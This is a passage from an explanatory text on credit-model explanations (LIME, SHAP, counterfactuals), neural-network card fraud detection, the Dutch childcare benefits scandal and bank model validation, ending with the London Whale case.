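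A local stand-in is easier to build because it only has to match the model near one applicant. The best-known tool of this kind, LIME, generates artificial cases that resemble the applicant, runs the model on each, gives the closest cases the most weight and fits a linear formula to the results. Near an applicant with three years at the address, 80% card use and no late payments, the two-unit network's score is exactly 120 − card use + 10 × years, so a linear formula can reproduce it. Above 90% card use, the second unit switches on and each further percentage point lowers the score by two points instead of one. If many of LIME's artificial cases lie above 90%, the fitted weight for card use will be wrong both above and below that threshold.

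### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide the proceeds of cooperation among the players. In credit scoring the facts are the players, and the lender divides up the gap between the applicant's score and that of a reference case, such as an approved applicant. Start with the reference case and switch its facts to the applicant's values one at a time, noting how much each switch changes the score. Because the order can matter, repeat this for every possible order and take the average for each fact. For fact j, the result is

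φⱼ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of facts, and the sum runs over every set S of facts that leaves out j. The term v(S) is the score when the facts in S have the applicant's values and all others have the reference values. The fraction with factorials is the share of orders in which exactly the facts in S come before j. The results for all n facts always add up to the whole gap between the applicant's score and the reference score.

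On a scorecard, the order of switching makes no difference, and the Shapley values are the shortfalls in the table above with the sign reversed. Choosing a reference case is therefore the same as choosing a baseline.

An exact calculation needs the model's score for every subset of facts, which means 64 runs for six facts and more than a billion for thirty. Lenders therefore use software that approximates the values, most often a package named SHAP. Grouping related facts first also reduces the number of runs. Nair and colleagues at the bank Wells Fargo do this in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022), where several measures of credit history can form one factor. They compare each refused applicant with an approved reference profile and report the factors with the largest values. The bank later applied for a patent on the procedure.

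Averaging over orders hides what happens when two facts act together. Suppose a model takes off 30 points only when card use is high and the address is recent. The applicant has both problems and the reference case has neither. If we change the reference case to match the applicant one fact at a time, the first change leaves the score the same and the second lowers it by 30 points, whichever fact comes first. Each fact therefore gets an average of 15 points, even though either lowering card use or staying longer at the address would restore all 30.

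A different model might take off the 30 points if either card use is high or the address is recent. For an applicant with both, each fact again gets 15 points, but changing only one restores nothing. Two refused applicants could therefore receive identical reasons even though one needs to fix only one problem and the other needs to fix two.

Interactions can also distort the ranking. Suppose the first model takes off another 20 points for a recent loan application. Its Shapley value is 20, so it comes first on the notice, even though the applicant would regain only 20 points without it and 30 with lower card use. Splitting an interaction equally is only one convention. *Aumann-SHAP* (2026) tests an alternative on 138 low-scoring applicants in a German credit data set and finds that the order of the facts changes in about 12% of cases.

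The choice of reference case probably affects the reasons more than errors in the fitted model do. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, simulated credit files so that they knew every applicant's true risk. They fitted a large set of decision trees, refused the riskiest fifth of applicants, and compared each refused applicant with 50 people who had narrowly passed. Choosing the 50 for their similarity to the applicant, instead of at random, changed the leading reason in 32% of refusals. Replacing the fitted model with the true risk formula changed it in only about 7%.

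One of Sudjianto and Burakov's simulated applicants had an account more than 90 days overdue and was using 53% of the card limit. The random near-passers also used 53% on average, so missed payments accounted for more than the whole gap and card borrowing for none of it. When the same file and model were used with the similar near-passers, card borrowing became the main reason, because they had all missed payments too but used only 27% of their limits. Sudjianto and Burakov picked this case because the shift was unusually large.

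### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have reversed the decision. *Constraint-Reduced MILP with Local Outlier Factor Modeling for Plausible Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) gives the example of a lender telling an applicant with an income of £30,000 that £45,000 would have been enough. To find one, a program searches for the closest case that passes:

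minimise distance(x, x′) subject to score(x′) ≥ cut-off

where x is the applicant's actual file and x′ the altered one. The lender can rule out impossible changes, such as a shorter credit history.

For the applicant with 85 points, the search would find the two changes seen earlier, lower card use or a longer stay at the address. To call either one closest, the builder must decide whether cutting card use from 80% to 75% is a smaller change than two more years in the same home. Reporting both is more honest, but when a model uses hundreds of facts, there may be thousands of candidate changes.

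A counterfactual handles the interaction above correctly because it shows what the model would do, without dividing the effect on the score between facts. But it may leave out a fact that lowered the applicant's score by many points but is hard to change, such as an old default. If that fact was a principal reason, a counterfactual alone may not satisfy Regulation B.

The calculation can also fail as advice. It changes card debt and holds everything else fixed, but a person might pay off the card with a personal loan, which the model would also count.

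### How well the tools perform

*Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner and Spiess, 2023), a study by Stanford researchers and the nonprofit FinRegLab, is the broadest test of commercial tools. Its funders included JPMorgan Chase and the Mastercard Center for Inclusive Growth. The researchers built several credit models from real credit bureau files, then selected 3,000 card applicants with a predicted chance of default above 10% and treated them as refused. Tools from five companies and four open-source tools then produced four reasons for each refusal.

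Such reasons can't be checked against known correct answers, so the researchers tested them indirectly. In the first test, they looked for other applicants with nearly the same values on the four named facts. If the model approves many of these applicants, something other than the four facts must have been important. In the second, they improved the values of the four facts and counted how many refused applicants would then pass. They used four randomly chosen facts as a benchmark.

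| | SHAP, most harmful facts | LIME | Random facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookalikes approved, complex models | 4% | 28% | 33% |
| Lookalikes approved, logistic regression | 9% | 18% | 27% |
| Applicants who then pass, complex models | 13% | 3% | 2% |
| Applicants who then pass, logistic regression | 9% | 16% | 2% |

On the complex models, which used hundreds of facts, LIME did barely better than chance. SHAP did well on the first test if the tool picked the facts that most increased the applicant's risk. Tools that instead picked the facts with the largest effect in either direction did worse. They can list something that helped the applicant as a reason for refusal.

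The 4% figure makes SHAP look somewhat better than it is. People who match on four facts about missed payments will usually match on a dozen related ones, so the test shows that the reasons point to the right part of the file, but not that those four facts caused the refusal. The second test is closer to what an applicant would want to know. Even with the best tools, most people in that test were still refused, though many of the 3,000 started far from the cut-off.

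Tools of the same type also often disagreed. Two SHAP tools that picked the most harmful facts shared an average of 1.8 of their four reasons on the complex models and 2.4 on the logistic regression. Some disagreements were trivial, such as when one tool listed 30-day arrears and another listed 60-day arrears. When the researchers grouped facts into broader categories, agreement on the complex models rose to 2.25.

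The companies also had to suggest changes that would get each applicant approved within a year. Their suggestions worked for 80% of applicants on the logistic regression, but for only 36% on a set of decision trees and 27% on a large neural network. One company reached 98% on the trees by proposing an average of 235 changes per person. For roughly a third of applicants, the suggested changes involved none of the four facts that the same tool had given as reasons for the refusal. A single list of four facts is therefore unlikely to work well as both an explanation of the refusal and advice on getting approved.

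The credit bureau required the researchers to hide the names of some facts from the companies, so the study couldn't test the last step, in which lenders translate a model's facts into the phrases on a notice. A lender that compresses hundreds of facts into four phrases could lose a good deal of accuracy at that step.

### Disagreement and manipulation

*Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) found similar disagreements. SHAP and LIME agreed on eight of the ten most important facts in a credit model but ranked them quite differently. LIME ranked owning a home first, while SHAP ranked it eleventh.

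Testing which explanation is more faithful to the model does not always settle which one to use, because the tests can conflict too. Shanklin and colleagues prove that three common tests can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. For example, the model with the interaction takes off 30 points for high card use combined with a recent address, and 20 for a recent loan application. One test removes the stated reason and measures how much the score recovers. Removing card use returns 30 points and removing the loan application returns 20, so card use is the better reason by this test. Another test keeps only the stated reason and sets everything else to the reference values. Card use alone then takes off no points, while the loan application alone still takes off 20, so the loan application is the better reason. Shanklin and colleagues argue that the purpose of the explanation should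 decide which test to use. For applicants who want to improve their score, the removal test seems the better guide.

If methods used in good faith can disagree this much, a dishonest lender can choose the explanation that suits it. A refusal usually has several valid counterfactuals, and according to *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026), the lender can pick one that leaves out a sensitive fact. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (2025) shows that grouping ages into ranges can make age look less important to a decision.

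A builder can also design a model to produce misleading results from the tools. SHAP and LIME run a model on artificial cases, many of which look unlike any real applicant. A model can therefore use race to decide real cases and switch to a harmless decoy whenever a case looks artificial. *Rule of Thumb* (2026) reports a test of such a model in which SHAP ranked the decoy as the most important fact in 87% of explanations and race in only 4%. The paper's own method ranked race first in 90.5%, so better tools may detect this trick. But *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a survey, describes proofs that an owner can make an unfair model look fair to any auditor who relies on after-the-fact explanations without inspecting the model directly. These are researchers' demonstrations, and none of them caught a lender doing this.

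### Whether the reasons are worth having

Critics of reason-giving say that a reason can be plausible but false, like the stand-in's advice about credit cards, or can be true but useless to the applicant because the fact it cites is out of their control or is one of several hundred. Knight (2020), in *AI and Machine Learning-Based Credit Underwriting and Adverse Action Under the ECOA*, argued that the average consumer would find the reasons behind an AI refusal "utterly incomprehensible", and that lawmakers should relax or drop the requirement to give reasons when lenders use such models. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) describes a professional with a similar problem, a credit officer who receives SHAP values for twenty facts and doesn't know what they mean.

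Knight's objection is strongest for models that draw on shopping habits or social media. A reason such as "too many accounts with balances" is easy to understand, even if a neural network produced it. Although reasons make poor advice, they still have some value because improving a score is only one of their purposes.

Another purpose of giving reasons is to expose errors in the data. Someone who has never missed a payment can spot the mistake if "late payments" appears anywhere on the notice, so its rank and the lender's choice of baseline matter little. Most of the disagreements above concern the order of reasons or the choice between closely related facts, so they do limited harm here, much less than an explanation that omits the incorrect fact altogether.

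Having to give reasons for a model's decisions can also affect which model developers build. A developer who has to compute reasons for thousands of refusals is likely to notice that the model rewards overdue debt. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) gives a similar example, in which a decision tree refused an applicant but would have accepted the same person for a slightly larger loan. A counterfactual immediately exposed the fault, which the model's overall accuracy would have concealed. Blattner and Spiess note that some lenders constrain their models to make them easier to describe, and Equifax requires reasons to come from the model that produced the score rather than from a stand-in.

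This pressure is much more effective on careless builders than on dishonest ones. A lender could make its reasons harder to manipulate by committing to a method and reference group before it sees any applications, and by keeping both on file so that an examiner can recompute a sample of notices. That would stop the lender from choosing convenient reasons case by case. To detect a model built to deceive the explanation tool, the examiner would still need the model itself or a large sample of its decisions on real applicants.

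## Fraud detection: neural networks and who bears the loss

Card issuers began screening payments with neural networks in the early 1990s, more than twenty years before LIME and SHAP appeared. An issuer that blocks a suspicious payment owes the cardholder no adverse action notice, yet the networks spread through the industry within a decade and met little resistance. American law had already put most of the cost of card fraud on businesses rather than cardholders, so an issuer with a bad model lost its own money and soon discovered the problem.

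### Rules that counted payments

Card issuers first fought fraud by closing an account when the customer reported the card missing. This did not help against counterfeit cards or cards stolen from the post, because the customer might notice nothing until the next monthly statement. To catch such fraud sooner, issuers wrote rules. Mellon Bank's system flagged any account with more than four transactions in a day, according to *Neural network proves potent ally in war against credit card fraud*, a 1993 American Banker report. This rule flagged legitimate customers who were on holiday and missed thieves who made only three large purchases.

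Other rules combined two limits, such as more than X transactions in 24 hours and more than Y dollars. *Fraud detection using predictive modeling* (Gopinathan, Biafore and colleagues), a patent that the software company HNC filed in September 1992, gives hypothetical results for two choices of X and Y. One catches 20% of frauds with 200 false alarms per fraud caught, and the other catches 8% with 20 false alarms per fraud caught. A bank with 1,000 frauds a year would catch 200 of them with 40,000 false alarms, or 80 with 1,600 false alarms. Analysts could add conditions by hand, but they had to start again whenever thieves changed their methods.

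Every customer faced the same limits under these rules. HNC's design instead kept a profile of each customer's habits, which it updated with a moving average:

new average = (1 − α) × old average + α × latest value

In the monthly version, α is 1/6 once a profile is at least six months old. A customer who has averaged 600 dollars a month and spends 1,200 this month gets a new average of 5/6 × 600 + 1/6 × 1,200 = 700. The network received the profile along with details of the current payment, such as its amount, time and type of shop. Six purchases in a day could then raise the score of someone who rarely used the card but barely affect that of someone who shopped daily.

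Because fraud is rare, HNC trained the network on a sample with about ten honest accounts for every fraudulent one. A network trained on such a high share of fraud will tend to overstate the chance of fraud in real payments unless someone corrects its scores. It can still rank payments well, which is enough for a bank deciding which ones to check first.

The best-known early test of a neural network for fraud detection appears in *Credit Card Fraud Detection with a Neural-Network* (1994), by Sushmito Ghosh and Douglas Reilly. They trained their network on a large sample of one issuer's transactions in which the frauds were already known. The frauds included lost, stolen and counterfeit cards, mail-order fraud, false applications and cards that never reached their owners. They then tested the network on all account activity from a later two-month period. It found about ten times as many fraudulent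 accounts as the issuer's rules did, with a twentieth of the false alarms.

Testing on later months was a good choice, since a model in use must always detect newer frauds than those in its training data. But Ghosh and Reilly were evaluating a product that their own company, Nestor, sold to banks, and they compared it with rules, a weak baseline. A scorecard that used the same facts might have done nearly as well, so the result is better evidence against crude rules than for opaque models.

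Mellon's experience after installing Nestor's system supports the direction of the result. Under the old rules, staff looked into as many as 1,000 flagged transactions a day, made about 150 calls to customers and found one fraud a week. Seven months after the change, American Banker reported, the system was flagging about 400 accounts a day, and staff made 120 calls and found four frauds a day. They needed 30 calls to find a fraud, compared with about 1,050 before. The number of flags fell by only 60%, far less than a twentyfold reduction, but it also depends on the bank's cut-off. Mellon expected its fraud losses for 1993 to fall by 40%. The fall in losses matters more to a bank than the 28-fold rise in detections, since a thief may already have spent a good deal by the time staff detect the fraud.

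### Falcon and its reasons

HNC started in 1986 with government contracts and used its early networks to look for tanks hidden among boulders and trees. It introduced its card fraud system, Falcon, in September 1992, according to a press release that Strickland (1993) reposted as *Visa, HNC Inc. develop neural network as a weapon to fight fraud*. A year later, Falcon was monitoring about 25 million accounts for nine large clients, who paid between $250,000 and $2 million. HNC and its customers said the systems typically paid for themselves within a year.

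By the late 1990s, 16 of the world's 25 largest card issuers used Falcon, as did most of the top 50 in the United States (American Banker's *Card Briefs*). In 2001 HNC's products helped screen 85% of American credit card transactions. Fair Isaac, the scorecard company, later bought HNC. It is now called FICO and still sells Falcon. Banking Day's *AI-Driven Defence* reports that Falcon covers more than 4 billion cards and that over 10,000 institutions contribute data.

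This pooling of data began with a small group of banks that agreed to cooperate in 1992, according to Machine Learning Times. It lets each bank learn from frauds that others have already suffered. The network is already hard to understand because it is complex, and pooling makes it harder because a bank can't inspect the competitors' customer records used to train it.

Falcon gave the reasons for its scores to the bank's fraud analysts. The 1992 patent describes a screen that shows the analyst a score, the reasons behind it and the customer's recent transactions. FICO's *Explainable AI in Fraud Detection* explains how a later version, for which the company filed a patent in 1996, picks the reasons. For each fact about a payment, the software sorts past payments into bins during training and records the typical scores in each bin. When a new payment gets a high score, the software checks which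 of the bins it falls into have typical scores closest to its own. Suppose a payment scores 900. Past payments that followed five others within an hour averaged 850, while those with no recent cash withdrawal averaged 120, so the software gives the burst of purchases as the first reason.

This method identifies facts that usually accompany a high score, which may differ from the facts that produced a particular score. A fact that has no effect on the network's score could be listed as a reason because it often occurs alongside one that does. FICO compared the method with LIME on a sample of high-scoring frauds. The two gave the same three leading reasons in 11% of cases and shared two of the three in 53%. In one case, LIME listed declined PINs as a reason when there had been none. FICO concluded that its own method was better, but it had an interest in that result.

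In fraud detection, a wrong reason for flagging a transaction does limited damage, because an analyst who reads "many purchases in an hour" can call the customer and ask whether they made them. A refused loan applicant has only the notice, and lenders don't call to check whether the main reason it gives is correct.

### What a mistake costs the bank

Congress capped cardholders' losses in 1970, long before Falcon. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, a cardholder owes at most 50 dollars for unauthorised use of a credit card, and nothing for use after the issuer learns of the loss or theft. In court, the issuer must prove that the cardholder authorised the charge. Crestar Bank failed to do so when it sued Eric Cheevers for a balance of 4,231.76 dollars, most of which he said he had not authorised. The D.C. Court of Appeals held that he was not liable for the disputed charges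 and had not needed to use the formal billing-dispute procedure first. America's Credit Unions' *Credit Card Liability Limits, How Card Issuers Are the Big Loser* notes that the credit card cap, unlike the one for debit cards, has no deadline for reporting fraud.

An invented case shows how this affects a bank's choice of model. Of 100,000 payments, 100 are fraudulent. A missed fraud costs $500, and each alert, right or wrong, costs $5 in staff time. For simplicity, the bank bears the whole fraud loss.

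| | No checks | Rules | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frauds caught | 0 | 40 | 70 |
| False alarms | 0 | 2,000 | 700 |
| Cost of missed frauds | 50,000 | 30,000 | 15,000 |
| Cost of alerts | 0 | 10,200 | 3,850 |
| Total cost to the bank, in dollars | 50,000 | 40,200 | 18,850 |

The bank should buy the network if running it costs less than $21,350 more than running the rules, and it can work this out without reading the network's weights. But if customers bore the fraud losses, the bank would pay only for the alerts, so its cheapest option would be to check nothing. Customers would then lose $50,000, and the bank would have no direct financial reason to care which model was better.

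The bank can fill in such a table because it soon learns whether most payments were fraudulent. A cardholder who sees an unfamiliar charge disputes it, and the issuer can reverse the payment through a chargeback, which reclaims the money from the merchant's bank. Within a month or two, the bank has a fairly good count of the frauds it missed. The count is imperfect, because some customers overlook small charges and others dispute payments they did make, but it is good enough to show when a model is deteriorating. HNC's patent includes a routine that tracks the detection rate and false alarms, and signals the need for a new model when performance falls below a set level.

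Most errors are also reversible. The bank can refund a fraudulent charge, and a customer whose legitimate payment it declined can usually confirm the payment or use another card. Even so, a blocked account waited an average of 11 days for an investigator under Mellon's old rules, before Nestor's network cut the wait to two days.

Loss caps do not protect customers from false alarms, however. Suppose the bank in the example lowers its cut-off and catches five more frauds but raises 400 more false alarms. It saves 2,500 dollars and spends 2,025 on the extra alerts, for a net gain of 475 dollars. If each false alarm also costs a customer the equivalent of 10 dollars in trouble, customers lose 4,000 dollars in total. That loss affects the bank only if they complain or switch to another card, and the merchant who loses the sale has even less influence on the cut-off.

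Online shopping shifted fraud losses to merchants, because the card companies' rules made them cover bogus online charges and pay a 25-dollar fee as well. HNC's chief executive said that fraud might exceed 10% of online merchants' revenue, compared with less than 1% for traditional shops. *EFalcon Preys on Credit Fraud* (1999) reports that HNC therefore launched a version of Falcon for merchants in 1999.

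### Money laundering, where the answers rarely come

HNC tried to repeat its fraud-detection success in detecting money laundering. It announced Falcon for Money Laundering on the morning of 11 September 2001, according to CU Times' *Major vendor now bids to throw neural net over money launderers* (2001). The company later said that on that day "the stereotypical money launderer was a drug dealer". Banks soon had to look for terrorists' money as well, but they had very few known cases to train a network on.

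Even for ordinary laundering, a bank has no equivalent of the chargeback. The customer who launders money won't complain, and often no victim can see the account. When staff find a payment suspicious, an American bank reports it to the Treasury and usually doesn't hear whether they were right. Laundering that the bank misses mostly stays hidden. In the table above, the bank could fill in the cost of alerts but not the number of frauds caught or missed.

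A network for this task therefore has to train largely on the staff's past decisions about what to report. It can become very good at predicting those decisions, including the mistaken ones. If investigators have always ignored a certain kind of company, the network will probably rank it low, and that ranking will count as correct in a test against their past reports.

Like the banks, examiners don't know which customers are laundering money, so they look mainly at process. They check whether the bank has assessed its risks, set its alerts to match them, investigated alerts on time and recorded why staff reported or dismissed each one. A rule that flags cash deposits above a certain amount is easy to defend with a memo explaining the amount. A neural network might find more launderers, but the bank would struggle to prove it. Supervisors also expect banks to compare a model's predictions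 with outcomes, which banks do routinely for card fraud but mostly can't do for money laundering.

Money laundering also differs in who bears the loss. A bank that lets laundered money through does not normally lose that money, but regulators may fine it heavily if they find its controls inadequate. This gives the bank a reason to err on the side of reporting. An innocent customer may lose an account as a result, and US law forbids the bank to reveal that it has reported them.

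### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In the Netherlands, families bore the losses when the tax authority's benefits office wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud and made many of them repay large sums at once. Some lost their homes. The scandal brought down the government in January 2021. A statistical model that helped the office choose whom to check became the scandal's best-known symbol.

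The office ran this model every month from April 2013 to November 2019 on new and changed applications for childcare and rent benefits. A letter to parliament from the junior finance minister (Staatssecretaris van Financiën, 2021) describes how it worked. Staff had collected thousands of applications that officials had already judged correct or incorrect, and an algorithm looked for indicators that separated the two groups. For childcare, the indicators included income, debts to the office, having a partner, and the distance from home to the childcare provider. Each application got a score between 0 and 1. The average was 0.05, and more than 90% of applications scored below 0.2. Officials then checked as many of the highest-scoring applications by hand as they had time for.

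Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) calls the model a black box with a self-learning algorithm. The Ministerie van Financiën's *Gegevensbeschermingseffectbeoordeling* (2021), a data protection assessment, also calls it self-learning, but says that training produced a scorecard of indicators and weights. Some of these depended on combinations, such as having few children and a distant childcare provider. The office refitted the model as new cases came in. An expert could probably have read any one version, so "black box" describes how the office used the model better than it describes the model's mathematics.

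Secrecy made the model opaque. The officials who checked an application saw neither its score nor why it had been selected. That may have kept the score from biasing them, but it also kept them from noticing when an application had been selected for a bad reason. Parents who asked what was wrong with their application often got no answer. The office also kept poor records. When it analysed the model in 2022, it could not recover the 2014 indicator scores from its archive, and it could not isolate the effect of any single indicator because indicators and weights had changed so often. It approved the data protection assessment in March 2021, eight months after it shut the model down for breaching data protection rules.

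The 2022 study, *Analyse risicoclassificatiemodel Toeslagen*, compares the people whom officials checked after the model selected them with everyone who received the benefit. For childcare, the averages were:

| | Selected | All recipients |
|---|---|---|
| Without Dutch nationality | 21% | 4% |
| With a partner | 23% | 86% |
| Applicant's yearly income, in euros | 14,948 | 38,485 |
| Number of children | 1.8 | 1.8 |

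Low-income families receive the largest benefits and can therefore run up the largest overpayments, which explains part of the pattern. But until October 2018, the childcare model raised the score of anyone without Dutch nationality. Staff had included this indicator partly because of a fraud involving Bulgarians and partly because they believed foreigners made more mistakes on the forms. Its weight shrank as the training data came to include more correct applications from foreigners. Another indicator used the time since a person had received a citizen number to estimate how long they had lived in the country. The median was 2 years for the selected group and 28 years for all recipients, so removing the nationality indicator left a close substitute in place.

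In July 2020 the Dutch Data Protection Authority ruled that using nationality had been unlawful and discriminatory, and imposed a fine the following year. The Staatssecretaris van Financiën (2022) conceded that the office should not have used the model in this form.

### What the model did, and what officials and the law did

Between 2014 and 2019, the model selected childcare applications 26,054 times. Officials stopped the benefit in 39% of these cases, reduced it in 24%, left it unchanged in 30% and raised it in 7%, according to *Data-analyse uitkomsten handmatige behandeling na selectie door het Risicoclassificatiemodel Toeslagen*. If every stop or reduction corrected a real error, 63% of the model's selections were correct, compared with one in eleven of the fraud network's alerts in the invented case.

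But these were officials' decisions, and many may have been wrong. Officials could cut a benefit that a family was entitled to if the parents failed to send documents or the office lost them. By law, the office had to send a reminder before stopping the benefit of anyone who had not fully answered its first letter. In 6,699 of the 10,181 stoppages, officials sent a first letter but no reminder. A later sample of 600 childcare files that the model had selected contains 67 objections or requests for review, of which 46 succeeded. The researchers chose the files by outcome, so the sample was not representative, but a success rate of about two in three suggests that many families who never objected would have won.

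The office also used the results of these checks to retrain the model. If a family lost its benefit because an official mislaid a contract, its application could become a training example of an incorrect application. The office added some randomly chosen applications, which made the sample of families more representative but did not correct officials' mistakes. Card issuers avoid much of this problem because cardholders can say whether they made a charge.

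Until the end of 2019, officials applied the law so strictly that they could stop the benefit and reclaim it if some information was missing or a parent had not paid a small part of their own contribution. A family that had received 10,000 euros and still owed its childcare provider 100 could have to pay back all 10,000. The model did not calculate these debts or determine who owed them.

*Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024) reports the benefits office's test of whether families selected by the model fared worse than others. Staff compared 1,200 files that the model had selected with 1,200 from other checks and found no sign of harsher treatment. Two outside professors reviewed the work. Officials had phoned the family or a third party in 140 of the model's cases and 83 of the others. Among childcare families, 146 of 500 selected by the model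 were recognised victims of the scandal, against 145 of 500 in the comparison group. These figures exclude files that the researchers had picked because the family was a recognised victim.

Those numbers are good evidence that the harm came mostly from what happened after selection, but weaker evidence that the model was harmless. The office had also checked the comparison families because it considered them high-risk, and the comparison group for rent benefit turned out to be unsuitable. The study did not examine whether the model had been right to select anyone. Officials also marked the childcare families selected by the model for manual checks of all future changes more often, in 233 of 600 cases against 186 for the comparison families.

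The model's main effect was to determine who went through this process. Staff time fixed the number of checks, so choosing applications at random would have spread the harm over other families. It would probably also have reduced the harm, since fewer of those families would have had a mistake to find. Instead, the checks fell disproportionately on poor single parents and on foreigners. Of the 20,022 people whom the model selected for childcare checks, 4,451 had been recognised as victims by the start of 2024. There were tens of thousands of victims in all, so most must have come to officials' attention in other ways. However, the model's influence went beyond these selections, because the office also passed the scores to fraud investigation teams and used them to choose addresses for joint inspections. The accountancy firm PwC found in 2023 that using the scores in joint inspections had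 not directly led to cuts in benefits.

In February 2024, a parliamentary inquiry found that the model had led to unequal treatment and stigma, and that its builders had not corrected statistically for bias. But its main conclusion, according to the Dutch House of Representatives' *Parliamentary committee of inquiry into Fraud Policy and Public Service Provision*, was that all three branches of government had been "blind to their inhumane and unjust treatment of citizens".

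The office's incentives were nearly the opposite of a card issuer's. Amnesty International reports that the tax authority had to recover enough money from supposed fraudsters to cover the cost of its fraud detection. Money wrongly reclaimed from a family therefore counted as income unless the family got the decision overturned, and an objection took about four months on average. Families selected by the model can claim compensation if they were victims of the wider scandal, but the 2024 study did not settle whether the government owes them anything for the selection itself.

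## How banks and their supervisors validate models

When the Dutch benefits office studied its risk model in 2022, it could not recover the 2014 indicator scores. By then, American supervisors had spent more than a decade urging banks to keep such records and to have models checked by people who had not built them. Regulation B had already required lenders to validate scorecards that use age, but it did not specify who should do it. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*. The guidance covered all of a bank's models and described who should check them. Bankers call it SR 11-7, after its Federal Reserve number. On 17 April 2026 the agencies replaced it with a shorter and looser text, SR 26-2.

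### One loan model, step by step

Suppose a bank has built a scorecard that estimates each applicant's chance of defaulting on a personal loan within a year. The bank first enters it in an inventory of all the models it uses or is developing, with its purpose, its owner and the decisions that depend on it. Without this inventory, the bank may not notice that several of its models rely on the same house-price forecast and would fail together if that forecast were wrong.

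The developers then document the design, the data and the reasons for their choices in enough detail for a competent person new to the model to follow. If they used a stand-in for something they could not measure, such as average local pay in place of an applicant's income, they must say so and justify it.

Next, a validator reviews the model's conceptual soundness, or whether its design suits its purpose. The validator checks whether the past borrowers resemble the people who will now apply and whether published research supports the method. The validator also changes the inputs slightly to see whether the score jumps, changes several at once to look for interactions, and tries extreme values. A scorecard built on salaried employees may pass these checks and still be wrong for freelancers, so the validator records what the bank may use it for.

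After a year, the bank can compare predictions with outcomes. Here are invented results for 10,000 loans:

| Risk band | Loans | Predicted defaults | Expected range | Actual defaults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 6,000 | 60 | 45 to 75 | 66 |
| Middle | 3,000 | 120 | 99 to 141 | 150 |
| High | 1,000 | 100 | 81 to 119 | 160 |

The range shows where the count should fall 95% of the time if the model is right. For n loans with a predicted default rate p, it is

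np ± 1.96 √(np(1 − p))

A third more borrowers defaulted than the model predicted, so a bank that set its interest rates by those predictions has charged too little. The model's AUC might still look fine, because it puts the three bands in the right order. The formula assumes that borrowers default independently, but in a recession many default together, so a validator should check whether the economy explains the excess defaults before concluding that the model is wrong.

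Monitoring continues for as long as the bank uses the model. Staff check that the data feeds still work and that nobody has altered the code without approval. They also count how often loan officers override the score. Frequent overrides, or overrides that turn out better than the model, suggest that the model needs rebuilding. Under the 2011 guidance, banks were to review every model at least once a year and validate any material change. If a validator found serious faults, the bank was to stop using the model or restrict it tightly until someone fixed them.

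### Effective challenge

The Federal Reserve and OCC called the principle behind these steps "effective challenge", which they defined as "critical analysis by objective, informed parties" who can get a model changed. Those parties need skill, independence and standing.

An unskilled validator can check only that the paperwork is complete. A validator who reports to the developers, or whose bonus depends on the model's launch, has a reason to overlook faults. The supervisors didn't think a model's users could serve as validators, because users rarely object to errors that benefit them. A trader, for instance, is unlikely to complain about a risk model that permits larger bets.

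The Australian government lawyers who questioned Robodebt's averaging in 2014 had the skill to see the problem but lacked the standing to stop the scheme. Standing is the hardest of the three to establish from an organisation chart, so the 2011 guidance suggested looking at a bank's record for cases in which validation had led to a change in a model or its use. If a validation team has approved 200 models without changing any, the bank's developers may be excellent, but an examiner should suspect that the bank ignores the team.

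### When the model is a neural network

A bank can list a neural network in its model inventory as easily as a scorecard, although the entry must identify the version of the data used to train it. Documenting the network is harder because its developers can justify the inputs and the training method but not any particular weight.

The review of conceptual soundness changes most. An auditor could check all 27 combinations on the three-fact scorecard. A network with forty inputs, each tested at just three values, has about 12 billion billion combinations. The validator can try only a tiny fraction of them, and the network may perform well on those and badly on others.

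The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) accepts that for some models, interpretability measures or a comparison with other models may be more practical than a review of theory. Interpretability measures include tools such as SHAP, which often give conflicting explanations for the same applicant. These tools are probably more useful to a validator than to the applicant, because the validator can average their results over thousands of cases and look for absurd patterns, such as overdue debt raising the score.

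The validator can fit a plain scorecard to the same data for comparison. Suppose the network and the scorecard each approve 7,000 of 10,000 applicants but disagree about 600. The bank lends to the 300 whom only the network approved and learns within a year or so how many default. It refuses the 300 whom only the scorecard approved, so it never finds out whether they would have repaid. To test the network's refusals, the bank would have to lend to some of these people anyway and accept the losses. Even when the two models agree, they may share a mistake, since they learned from the same records. The 2011 guidance warned that a close match could give a bank false comfort.

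Frequent retraining also makes validation difficult. If a bank refits its network every week, a review that takes two months is out of date before it ends. The validator has to check the refitting procedure instead, for instance by limiting how far scores may move in a week before a person must approve the new version.

### When the vendor withholds the code

Many banks buy their models from vendors, who often treat the code and training data as trade secrets. Supervisors have never accepted this as a reason to skip validation. The 2011 guidance applied equally to purchased models, and the Federal Reserve and the other agencies write in the 2026 text that the principles still apply when a bank receives neither code nor data.

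The bank can ask the vendor how it designed the model, what kind of data it used and how the model performed in tests. It can also run the model on its own past customers and compare the scores with what happened. This works well for card fraud, where the bank soon learns which transactions were fraudulent, but poorly for money laundering. If the vendor trained the model on data pooled from many banks, that data may include the customers in the test, which would make the model look more accurate than it is. The test is fair only if it uses customers from after the training period.

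Without the code, a validator cannot check whether the software carries out the method the vendor describes. JPMorgan's staff had access to their own model in 2012 and still missed a mismatch between the described method and the software.

### The London Whale

JPMorgan lost about 6.2 billion dollars in 2012 on credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies pay their debts. The losses came from the London desk of its Chief Investment Office, which invested the bank's surplus deposits. Other traders called the man who took the enormous positions the London Whale.

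The office measured its risk by value at risk (VaR), which here meant the loss it should exceed on only one trading day in twenty. In January 2012 its VaR exceeded the bank's limits. At the end of that month the office switched to a new model, which cut the figure overnight from 132 million dollars to 66 million, according to the Senate subcommittee that investigated the affair. The traders kept adding to their positions after the switch.

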